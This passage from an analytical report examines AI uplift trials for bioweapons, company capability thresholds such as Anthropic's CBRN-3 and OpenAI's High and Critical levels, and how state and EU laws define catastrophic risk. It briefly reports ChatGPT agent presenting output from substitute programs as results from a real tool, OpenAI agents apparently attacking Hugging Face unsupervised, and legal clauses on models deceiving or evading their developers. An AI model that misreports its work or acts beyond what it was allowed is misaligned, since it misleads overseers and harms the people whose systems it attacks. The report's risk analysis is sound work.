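The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between the other two groups'. Some of the apparent error is luck, because only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks. The internet group's five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 15%, so a forecast of 12% for that group was not clearly wrong. The range for the AI group is about 1% to 13%, so the 27% forecast was much too high and the superforecasters' 16% was somewhat too high.

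The virologists' forecasts were furthest from both results, but they may have overestimated beginners more than they overestimated AI. Their medians imply that AI multiplies success by about 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI doubles it. The later statistical model of the trial estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, but its interval included both 1.3 and 2.

Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in the comparisons they tested between groups, and all the forecasts concerned a single trial. The results therefore do not establish that superforecasters generally understand biology trials better than biologists.

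### From a laboratory result to an outbreak

Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%. A quarter of the respondents said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold gap.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The range of answers also narrowed, which may have been because the evidence persuaded people or because they moved towards the group. These effects can't be separated because respondents saw the results and the forecasts at the same time.

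The researchers asked for conditional estimates to find out how a more alarming trial would affect forecasts. They asked respondents to suppose that someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models and got a particular result, and to estimate the chance of an outbreak given that result. The researchers then took the median.

The median risk was 0.3% if 5% of both the internet group and the AI group completed the core tasks, and 0.7% if the AI group's rate rose to 25%. The claim that a fivefold uplift would go with about twice the risk is based on these two figures. With a success rate of 50%, the median was 1.3%.

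These three medians lie almost on a straight line, with each additional ten percentage points of success adding slightly more than 0.2 percentage points of risk. Extending the line back to zero success gives a risk of about 0.2%. This rough extrapolation suggests that forecasters attribute most of today's risk to sources other than novices with chatbots, such as laboratory accidents, states or trained scientists.

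The doubling also reflects more than the harm that novices alone would cause. A forecaster who learns that new models help beginners five times as much may infer that AI is advancing faster than expected and that trained biologists are getting more help too, and the 0.7% includes the effect of these inferences. The forecasters did not expect a fivefold increase. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted a median of 7% for the AI group in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial.

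Nobody will be able to check the conditional estimate soon. If no trial produces a fivefold uplift, the condition is never met and the estimate cannot be scored. If one does, the difference between 0.3% and 0.7% a year will still be very hard to detect. The chance of ten years without an outbreak is 97% at the lower rate and 93% at the higher one. Ten years without an outbreak would therefore move someone who thought the two rates equally likely from 50% to 49% confidence in the higher one. Even an outbreak in the first year would raise their confidence only from 50% to 70%.

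It is easier to check whether forecasters change their minds when a condition they named seems to have been met. In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The study drew on 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The institute describes it, in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, as the largest study ever of expert views on AI-enabled bioweapons.

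By the time of the later survey, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of individual virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Yet the survey's median was again 0.3%, for an outcome slightly easier to meet. The two groups of respondents were different, a team of virologists should outscore its individual members, and the condition included other capabilities, all of which could explain the unchanged median. But people may also say a milestone would alarm them and then, when it comes, find reasons why it doesn't count.

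### The sceptical case in 2024

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argued that the evidence did not justify so much concern. Before accepting that a model increases biological risk, they wanted a sound account of how it would do so and a reliable way to test that account.

Peppin and colleagues found four studies of language models. One was a classroom exercise that did not compare the chatbots with the internet. The others were the early RAND and OpenAI trials and a test by Anthropic, none of which reported a clearly significant gain. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had taken part in three of the four, so the studies were not fully independent. Peppin and colleagues added that getting information is only an early part of an attack, and they cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

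They were also unimpressed by biological design tools. Even the protein structures predicted by AlphaFold were less useful in drug design than structures measured by experiment, partly because AlphaFold could not account for conditions such as acidity and temperature. They expected progress to be uneven and hard to predict because biological data are expensive and often proprietary. They concluded that biological harm from AI was a future risk and wrote that dismissing it altogether "would be irresponsible". Three of them worked for Cohere and one for Mistral AI, companies that sell language models and might prefer light regulation, but most of the others were academics.

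The weakest step in the argument is concluding from "no significant uplift" that current models did not meaningfully increase the risk. The RAND and OpenAI trials were too small to support that conclusion.

The figure of 30,000 people is also less comforting than it looks, because AI could raise it substantially by helping only a small fraction of those who lack the skills. Suppose ten million others have some training in biology. If AI gave one in a thousand of them the missing skills, the number of capable people would rise by 10,000, or a third.

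Peppin and colleagues mainly recommended studying every step from an idea to the release of a pathogen. But no ethical study can include the last step, so a regulator who insisted on evidence about every step would never act.

Later trials partly supported both sides. Zhang and colleagues' results on written and computer-based tasks make it implausible that chatbots offer no more help than a search engine. But the Active Site trial supports the sceptics' point that better information need not lead to success in the laboratory, at least with the models of mid-2025.

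The advice to concentrate on models built for biology has held up less well, because general-purpose models now outscore virologists on troubleshooting questions. The evidence on design tools is mixed. Researchers have used AI to generate working viruses that infect bacteria, which is more than the tools of 2024 had achieved. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. Developers are releasing many more tools, but the count doesn't measure how good the tools are or whether they would help an attacker.

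### From a test to a decision

A company has to decide whether to release a model before this argument is settled. Anthropic describes its policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, under which it must introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a stated level of ability. That level is defined by what the model could help someone do, which no test measures directly, so someone has to judge from benchmark scores, trials and experts' impressions whether the model has exceeded it.

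OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model that reaches the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the process.

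### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons was called CBRN-3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches it if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" with "obtaining, producing, or deploying CBRN weapons". (STEM means science, technology, engineering and mathematics.)

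Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had reached this threshold, but said it "could not rule out the need" for the stricter safeguards and was still investigating. The model had clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers reported that its behavior was different in kind from anything they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same generation, had also improved, but Anthropic thought it was still far below the threshold.

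The company said it acted early because it wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them and expected to improve them through use. The safeguards included filters, which at first covered only biological weapons and were meant to block extended help with a project rather than answers about single facts. More than 100 security controls protected the model from theft.

Anthropic presented the stricter safeguards as a precaution that its policy permitted. But it also said the policy required them for any model it had not yet found to be far enough below a threshold, so the company's doubt may have made them compulsory. Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

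### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry applies to a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". Counterfactual assistance is help beyond what novices could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background".

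Using a fixed 2021 baseline avoids the "boiling frog" problem, in which a series of small increases in risk goes unnoticed. But a model can then be rated "High" even if it adds nothing to what people can already get from a competitor's model or one that is free to download. A "High" rating therefore does not establish marginal risk in the usual sense.

ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code, was the first model to which OpenAI gave this rating. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) admits that the company did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The tests pointed in different directions:

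- On questions about errors in laboratory protocols, it beat earlier models but still scored below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates.
- On virology troubleshooting, it did no better than earlier models.
- On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.
- When SecureBio asked it to use a protein-design tool, it failed to install the tool, wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the real thing.

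Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it would most help graduate students with laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model's mistakes could make even a semi-experienced person lose months of work.

OpenAI gave the rating because its previous models had already been close to the threshold, and it argued that a series of small improvements can push a model over it even if no single one looks important. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune (2025), said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards. OpenAI used almost the same wording for GPT-5 shortly afterwards.

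*Risky Business*, by NTI, a group that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed the rating as a significant step. *ChatGPT Agent*, a blog post, objected that OpenAI's standard for "High" security was so vague that outsiders could not check whether the company had met it. Precautionary ratings do have this weakness, because the company announces both the danger and the remedy, and readers have to trust it about both.

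### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic now has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, and another for novel ones, CB-2. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and then use them. The notes record that Mythos Preview had probably crossed this threshold, but that Anthropic considered the remaining catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible" with its safeguards in place.

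The split makes sense because the two dangers involve different people. Filters that stop a beginner from following a known route may do little to stop a specialist from designing something new, as Anthropic's misuse cases showed. The company would also learn nothing further from a single threshold once its models had crossed it.

CB-2 has been harder to define. In May 2026 Anthropic revised it "to better track the threat model of concern" and called the change a clarification. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, published by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, the old version concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new one concerns whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

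If that summary is accurate, the new version seems harder to meet. A model could make a competent team much more dangerous without being able to replace the best specialist in the field. Mythos 5, which Anthropic placed below CB-2, may be an example.

Anthropic also treated doubt differently in the two cases. In 2025, uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 was enough for the company to adopt stricter safeguards. In 2026, its doubts about Mythos 5 did not change its conclusion. The cases aren't identical, because the newer model already had safeguards against known weapons, but they suggest that an unclear result doesn't always lead to more protection.

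### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI went from doubt to a positive finding about Astra in less than four weeks. A model reaches the "Critical" cyber level if it can do either of two things. The first is to "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", and to do so "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". (A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.) The second is to plan and carry out, from start to finish, new kinds of cyberattack on "hardened targets" when a person supplies no more than a general goal.

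On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) went slightly further, saying that the model "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), the company believed that the model met it.

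By then OpenAI had evidence beyond benchmark scores. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working attacks. In another test, it found and used two more unknown flaws that were not part of the exercise. These results don't clearly show that Astra could do the same in "many" critical systems, and OpenAI did not say how many would be enough. AISI's later Zero Energy test fits the second condition better, since Astra took over a hardened simulated company, though it started inside the network.

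Testers can more easily determine whether a model has reached a cyber threshold of this kind than a biological one, because the cyber threshold concerns what the model can do by itself. They can let the model attack a copy of a real program and see whether the attack works. CBRN-3 and OpenAI's biological "High" level concern what a model enables a person to make, and nobody can safely let volunteers try to make it. Biological ratings are therefore more likely to remain at "we cannot rule it out".

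The decision whether to release Astra depended on its safeguards as well as its capabilities. The 2025 framework called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards for "Critical" models, and OpenAI concluded in September that it had them. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the models' refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. That is the chance of getting past the model's refusals alone. OpenAI also relies on filters, account monitoring and restricted access.

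| Model and decision | What the model must be able to do | Compared with | Company's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, CBRN-3 | "Significantly assist" people with "basic STEM backgrounds" | What is possible without language models | Could not rule it out |
| ChatGPT agent, High | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 | No definitive evidence, but treated as High |
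| Claude Mythos Preview, CB-1 | "Significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" | No baseline in the wording | Probably crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5, CB-2 | Replace leading specialists in making a novel weapon (paraphrase) | World-leading experts | Not crossed, but unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra, Critical | Develop zero-day exploits or carry out novel attacks alone | No human comparison | Met |

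### Acting on "we cannot rule it out"

If a company regards a gain of ten percentage points in novices' success as serious, and its trial gives a 95% interval from −4 to 24 points, the company has neither found a serious gain nor ruled one out.

Companies can respond to such a result in opposite ways. Gupta and colleagues distinguish early warning signs from confirmed risk. Their rule requires confirmed risk before a model crosses the threshold, so this model would stay below it. Anthropic's 2025 policy would require stricter safeguards unless other evidence showed that the model was far enough below the threshold. Choosing between these rules means deciding who bears the burden of proof, which statistics cannot settle.

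"We cannot rule it out" may also reflect the limits of the test more than the abilities of the model. A company that had done no testing could truthfully say the same. The statement was informative for Claude Opus 4 because Anthropic had used similar tests to conclude that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was safely below the threshold, and it could not conclude this from the new model's results. Such statements are still easy to misreport. The headline of Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) presents OpenAI's uncertainty as a finding, although the article's first sentence reads "might raise".

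The case for acting without proof rests on comparing the cost of a precaution with the damage it would be expected to prevent. Suppose that safeguards cost $10 million a year and that, if the model is dangerous, they lower the annual chance of a $1 trillion outbreak by 0.1 percentage points. They would then prevent an expected $1 billion of damage a year if the model is dangerous, so they are worth having if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1%. If withholding the model cost $500 million a year and had the same benefit, that chance would have to exceed 50%.

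The figures are invented, and nobody could check a number like the 0.1 points. But the comparison shows why doubt can justify a filter without justifying a ban. Even a filter is hard to justify if an attacker can download an equally good model, because it then prevents much less harm but hinders researchers just as much by blocking their legitimate questions.

The other reason not to wait for trial results is that they can arrive too late to inform the decision. The Active Site trial tested Claude Opus 4 with people who had roughly the background that CBRN-3 describes, but its results came out nine months after Anthropic's decision, when the company was already selling newer models. The results suggest that the safeguards may have prevented little harm from beginners during that time. Anthropic couldn't have known this in May 2025, so the results don't show that its decision was a mistake.

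A more serious objection is that this kind of precaution leads companies to add safeguards but never remove them. Small trials rarely rule out a risk, large trials finish after the model has been replaced, and doubts about each model carry over to the next. A company could answer this objection by stating in advance what trial result would lead it to remove a safeguard.

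## What the enacted laws require and what must be shown

Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to their models in 2025 under policies they had written themselves. Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish such a policy and follow it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

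All three states use the same core template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. The European Union's AI Act sets no death threshold and leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice.

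| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models and developers | Over 10²⁶ training operations; heavier duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue test |
| Harm | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property loss, in one incident | Same | Same | Significant impact on the EU market; no fixed number |
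| The model's part | Material contribution by one of three routes | Same | Same | Risk specific to the most advanced capabilities |
| Main duties of large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments | Same, with a framework "in detail"; file a disclosure statement | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement and, from 2028, a yearly independent audit | Under the code, assess risks and reduce them to an acceptable level before release |
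| Reporting of serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |

### A harm and a route to it

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in one long sentence. In the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the sentence has five parts:

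1. The risk must be "foreseeable and material".
2. The danger must be that something the developer does with a frontier model (building, storing, using or deploying it) "will materially contribute" to the harm.
3. The harm must be that over 50 people are killed or seriously hurt, or that property damage and losses exceed $1 billion.
4. The harm must arise from a single incident.
5. In that incident, a frontier model must do one of three things. It may give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It may, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it may evade the control of its developer or user.

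A risk meets the definition only if it involves at least one of the two kinds of harm and arises through at least one of the three routes. Neither help with a weapon nor 50 deaths is enough alone. Helping someone poison three people falls under the first route, but the harm is too small. If a model's bad engineering advice makes a bridge collapse and 60 people die, the harm is large enough but didn't arise through any of the three routes.

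*SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, sets out the full definition, but its opening synopsis can mislead. The synopsis shortens the definition to risks that "would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", which leaves out both the routes and the serious injuries.

Counting serious injuries can determine whether an attack passes the threshold. The sarin attack on the Tokyo underground killed thirteen people, far fewer than 50, but injured more than 5,500. On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries count together, so a similar attack would pass the threshold if at least 38 of the injured were seriously hurt.

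The words "single incident" exclude some large harms, such as a hundred separate ransomware attacks on hospitals that each cause two extra deaths. One attack on a supplier that many hospitals share could meet the threshold of more than 50 deaths. If it caused slightly more than two extra deaths per hospital, it would have to disrupt about two dozen hospitals. The statute doesn't specify whether self-spreading malware that moves through thousands of networks is one incident or thousands.

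Property includes intangible property, so the destruction of valuable data could count, but a fall in a company's share price does not. The total loss must exceed $1 billion, so a cyberattack that cost 1,000 companies exactly $1 million each would not meet the threshold. Lost sales may not count as loss of property.

The definition gives no probability at which a risk becomes "foreseeable and material", so a company has to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough. If it reuses older thresholds designed for harm to thousands of people, like those in OpenAI's 2025 framework, it could miss a risk that the statute covers.

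### Material contribution and expert-level help

SB 53 doesn't define "materially contribute". In ordinary usage, a material contribution is more than trivial but need not be the only or main cause. Uplift trials address this part of the definition most directly, because they measure whether people get further with a model than without it. But they can't show whether the gain is big enough to be material. If a trial finds a gain that is small in absolute terms but large in relative terms, a developer can cite the first figure and the state's attorney general the second.

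The developer's conduct must contribute to the harm, and that conduct includes storing a model. If thieves could copy a stored model and use it to make a weapon, storing it may be a catastrophic risk even if the public version refuses every harmful request. Tests of a model without its safeguards are therefore relevant legally as well as scientifically.

"Expert-level assistance" is also undefined, and it could mean at least two things. One is help as good as an expert would give, which a benchmark with an expert baseline measures fairly well, and the other is help that lets the user perform like an expert, which only a trial with people can measure. These readings can lead to different conclusions about the same model. OpenAI's o3 outscored most virologists on troubleshooting questions, but in the Active Site trial, novices who could use o3 and similar models were no more likely to complete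 the core laboratory tasks than novices without them.

The first reading fits the words better, since the statute describes what the model provides, not what the user achieves. But the user's achievement still matters under "materially contribute", because even expert advice contributes nothing to an attack if nobody can act on it. A developer therefore needs evidence of both what the model provides and what users achieve with it, and a high benchmark score alone satisfies only part of the definition.

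SB 53 doesn't say who must receive the help, so help to a trained virologist would count too. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold and OpenAI's "High" level for biology both concern people with a basic technical background. A company that tested only whether its model helps novices could miss a risk the law requires it to assess.

### Information that is already public

The definition excludes risks from information a model outputs if that information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data, such as a large language model. Legislators added this exclusion late, as one of several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. It writes a version of marginal risk into the law, because a developer isn't responsible for a model that only repeats what is already public.

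But SB 53's baseline differs from the usual one because it doesn't include other AI models. A company can't rely on the exclusion by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer, which avoids the "boiling frog" problem. The company could still argue that its model makes no material contribution when an attacker can download an equally good one, but it is unclear from the statute whether that argument works.

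The scope of the exclusion depends on what counts as a "substantially similar form". If a model reproduces a paragraph from a textbook, the exclusion clearly applies. If it takes facts from twenty papers, corrects the mistakes and puts the steps in order, every fact may be public even though the finished protocol is not. If a novice uploads a photograph of a failed experiment and the model explains what went wrong, a public source in similar form is unlikely to exist, because nobody has written about that experiment.

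The exclusion therefore protects a model most when the model acts like a search engine and least when it troubleshoots. The exclusion also covers only "information", so it probably doesn't protect an agent that designs DNA fragments or runs laboratory software for its user.

The existing evidence is mixed on whether the exclusion would apply. Novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial did far better on the Virology Capabilities Test with AI than with the internet alone, which suggests that the models supplied something people could not easily find. But participants in OpenAI's 2024 trial found a surprising amount of dangerous information without AI. OpenAI used the same reasoning that underlies the exclusion when it said that the doctor accused in the Indian ricin case had asked for information already available online.

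A trial with an internet-only control group can't by itself show whether the exclusion applies. The exclusion depends on whether the information is accessible, not on whether a typical person would find it, and the control group may miss a page that was available. Somebody has to read the model's output and look for a public equivalent. That will get harder as people post chatbots' answers online, because the statute doesn't specify whether a web page written by a model is a source "other than a foundation model".

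### Cyberattacks without human oversight

The weapons route covers a model that helps a person, but the cyber route covers only what a model does itself, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Suppose a hacker consults a model at every stage of an attack that shuts down a group of hospitals and causes 60 deaths. The harm is large enough and the model may have contributed materially, but the attack doesn't fit the cyber route because a person supervised it. If a terrorist consulted a model at every stage of making a chemical weapon, the case could fit the weapons route.

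Tests of agents therefore provide more direct evidence about the cyber route than trials of human hackers. RAND's trial measured how much AI helped people, which is valuable evidence about crime but only indirect evidence about this clause. Claude Mythos Preview did roughly what the clause describes when it took over AISI's simulated company network by itself, though no life or property was at risk. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra met its "Critical" cyber level is also relevant, because part of that level concerns attacks "without human intervention".

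How much human involvement counts as "meaningful" is unclear. Anthropic said that AI did 80 to 90% of the intrusion work in the 2025 espionage campaign. A court might well find meaningful oversight in the remaining 10 to 20% if the people involved chose the targets and approved the important steps, but probably not if they only started the system and came back the next day.

The statute also doesn't specify whose oversight counts. If the attacker's own oversight is enough, an attacker could take the attack out of the cyber route by supervising the agent closely. The third route would not clearly cover such an attack, because a model that does what its user wants has not evaded that user's control.

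Conduct can fit a route without being catastrophic, as the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face did. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, apparently with nobody directing them, but there are no public reports of injuries or of losses near $1 billion. The incident is still relevant to an assessment because it makes a more harmful attack of the same kind easier to foresee.

### Computation and revenue decide who must comply

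The three state laws define the companies they cover by training computation and revenue, not by any of these questions. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs. The count includes the original training and later changes such as fine-tuning. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, such a model. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

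Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would take about nine and a half months to perform 10²⁶ operations and about four weeks to reach the EU's figure of 10²⁵.

Whether the law applies depends on the computation used to train a model and the company's revenue, so a company with a large enough model would have to comply even if it proved that the model gave attackers no help. A model that took only 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train would not be covered, however much it helped them. These criteria make it easier to determine whether the law applies, because computation and revenue are simpler to establish than uplift and a company usually knows both before release. Evidence of uplift affects what a developer already subject to the law must assess and report.

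The evidence could eventually change which models and developers California's law covers. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must review recent developments and recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. It can only advise the legislature. The yearly review doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

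### Duties to publish, follow and report

Every frontier developer in California must publish a short transparency report with each new model, with basic facts such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set capability thresholds, reduce risks and protect unreleased models from theft.

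SB 53 doesn't require a controlled trial or any other particular test. A company could rely on benchmarks alone if its framework allowed that. But the company must comply with its own framework, so if it promised there to run a laboratory trial before each major release, it would be legally required to do so, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could easily afford that, although it might care more about the bad publicity.

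This arrangement gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since they can't violate commitments they haven't made. New York partly limits this by requiring a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. A company may change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If a framework under the law included a threshold such as Anthropic's CB-2, a revision that made the threshold harder to meet would presumably need such a justification.

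The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company ran a trial with ten people in each group, found no significant difference and announced that its model "gives no uplift", it might be taking a legal risk as well as making a statistical mistake. The prohibition exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption would protect a company that also explained how little such a small trial can show.

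Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Biological tests involve several of these, so outsiders may learn little more from the legal reports than they already do from system cards, which the law accepts as a way of complying. Illinois partly addresses this by giving an independent auditor access to unredacted material from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and followed its own framework. The audit could reveal that a company skipped a promised trial, but the auditor does not have to repeat the trial or decide whether the model is dangerous. California legislators removed a similar audit requirement, which would have started in 2030, from SB 53 before passing it.

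New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must list names, addresses, owners and contacts, but nothing about what the model can do, so the requirement is not a licence based on the model's capabilities. In both states the penalty for breaking the main duties rises to $3 million after the first violation.

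In all three states, these penalties apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must publish a basic transparency report and report critical incidents, but the civil penalty sections for those duties don't mention developers of that size.

Critical safety incidents are mostly events that have already caused harm, such as the theft of a model that leads to an injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face intrusion would not qualify merely because it was a serious breach, but it could qualify if the agents had deceived OpenAI in this way. A refused request for a bioweapon recipe would not qualify, so incident reports will not fill the gaps in the record of attempted misuse.

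California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers. California's protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report catastrophic risks from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including smaller models that the company's published framework need not cover. New York's final law has no such protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

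### Acceptable risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies its heavier duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A systemic risk is one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their foreseeable effects. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons as one example of such a risk.

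The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in this class if its computation exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Evidence can affect whether the heavier duties apply, because a company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its high capabilities (EY, 2025), and the Commission then decides whether the argument is well supported. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. An uplift trial might help either side, but a provider would also have to address other systemic risks, and a reassuring result in biology would not be evidence about those.

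The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They analyse each risk, decide whether it is acceptable, reduce it if it is not, and then assess it again. They must complete this process before putting the model on the market, and must give the EU's AI Office a report.

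This goes further than the American laws, which require a company to explain how it handles risk but don't limit how much risk is acceptable. But under the code the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which it must justify, so the difference is smaller than it looks. The AI Office can judge whether the company has done enough, and following the code doesn't conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

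The code has no equivalent of the 50-person threshold. Its rules on gathering information also set no fixed baseline like California's. They mention studying the capabilities of other models on the market, so signatories can consider what an attacker could already get from a competitor's model. Besides testing their models, signatories must estimate when they will have one that exceeds the highest risk level their existing models have reached.

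### One trial result under the definition

Suppose a large frontier developer tests a new model without safeguards in a laboratory trial. It randomly assigns 200 novices to use the internet alone and 200 to use the internet and the model. A harmless task stands in for producing a virus, and 20 people (10%) in the internet-only group complete it, compared with 50 (25%) in the group with the model. The gain is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 22, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

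California's law already applied to this company before the trial began. The result makes a biological attack with the model's help easier to foresee, but it doesn't prove a catastrophic risk. The company would next have to find out from the chat records what the model did for the successful participants. If it diagnosed their failed experiments as well as a specialist would, that supports a finding of "expert-level assistance", and the exclusion for public information probably doesn't apply. If it mostly found one published protocol that the control group had overlooked, the exclusion may cover much of the gain.

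The company must then connect one laboratory task to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. If the model helps only with that task, and four other steps each have a 50% chance of success, its help raises the overall chance from about 0.6% to 1.6%. Whether this is a material contribution is a legal judgement, which a larger trial could not settle. Reasonable people could disagree, but the weapons route, the expert-level help and the 2.5-fold increase would make it hard to dismiss the risk as immaterial.

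SB 53 lets the company release the model even if it concludes that the risk is catastrophic in the legal sense. The company must then do whatever its framework says, such as adding filters, and publish a summary of the assessment and its results no later than the release. In Illinois, from 2028, an auditor could check whether the company followed its framework. A signatory of the EU code would also have to decide whether the risk was acceptable and, if it wasn't, reduce it before putting the model on the market.

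If both groups had scored 10%, the company would still have had to publish a summary of the result. The interval would have run from about −6 to +6 points, so the company could reasonably have said that it found no large gain, but the result would not have ruled out a smaller one.

### Developers and models outside the laws

Smaller companies are the most obvious omission. A new company with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue can train a frontier model and avoid the heavier duties, including publishing a framework. A company that never uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model avoids the lighter duties too. SB 53 states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

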